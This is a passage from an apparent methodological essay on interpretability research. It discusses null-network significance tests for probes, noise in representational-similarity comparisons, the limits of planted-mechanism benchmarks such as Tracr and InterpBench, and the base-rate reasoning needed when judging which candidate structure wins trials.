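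The probes can succeed on random networks because a random layer scrambles information without necessarily destroying it. Many words have the same part of speech wherever they occur, so a probe can learn a word's part of speech from whatever distinguishes that word from others. A non-significant result therefore means that the probe's success is not good evidence that training put the information in the layer, though the layer may still contain it.

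The choice of null network determines what a significant result means. If the null networks for the geography experiment had also used random embeddings, they would probably have been easier to beat, and the result could have come from the embeddings alone. Keeping the embeddings isolates what the later layers add. Another option, shuffling the labels, mainly tests for chance associations in the data.

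The test also catches alignment maps that fit random networks perfectly, since p is then 1. But a significant result only rules out the chosen kind of null network. A trained network could pass because it learned a different mechanism that the surrogate also fits fairly well. For a claim about structure, T should therefore be how much better the favoured surrogate fits than its rival, not its raw fit. Some of the comparison networks should also be trained ones that solve the task in another way.

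### How far the results carry over

Unlike the neuroscientists whose methods Han and colleagues tested, people who study artificial networks can record every unit without noise and choose as many inputs as they like. In Han and colleagues' tests, recording all the target's units instead of 3,000 widened the gap in CKA scores between the right architecture and the others. Errors caused by noise and sparse recordings should therefore be less common in studies of artificial networks.

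When someone fits an additive surrogate and a tree to a language model, neither is likely to match the model's true structure exactly. Avitan and Golan regard this as a more fundamental limit on trials like theirs, in which one of the candidate models had always generated the data. Han and colleagues compared the two families without including the target's own architecture, which is closer to ordinary practice, and the scores overlapped heavily.

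Planted mechanisms are also tidier than those of most trained networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on transformers compiled by Tracr may not generalise to naturally trained ones. InterpBench narrows this gap with networks whose parameters are distributed much like those of ordinary networks. When researchers remove the parts that ACDC rejects, the accuracy of these networks also changes more like that of ordinary networks than the accuracy of Tracr's does. But InterpBench's networks are tiny and each runs only one algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same units and may have backup pathways.

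Gupta and colleagues argue that their benchmark is still informative because a method that fails on such simple networks won't succeed on large ones. That is a sensible presumption, but the small gradients are a reason not to treat it as a rule, since a method can fail because of how the mechanism was planted. One could check this by planting the same mechanism in several ways and comparing the methods' rankings.

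An overall success rate from such trials is less useful than a table of how often each structure wins when each of the others is true. Suppose there are 20 equally plausible structures, and one of them wins in 90% of the trials in which it is true and in 5% of the trials in which any given rival is true. When it wins, the probability that it is true is only 0.9/(0.9 + 19 × 0.05), or about 49%, because there are 19 rivals that could have led to a false win. Avitan and Golan found this kind of bias in a ResNet-50 trained to match images with text. It often won when another network had generated the data, so a win for it was weaker evidence than a win for a network that seldom won by mistake.
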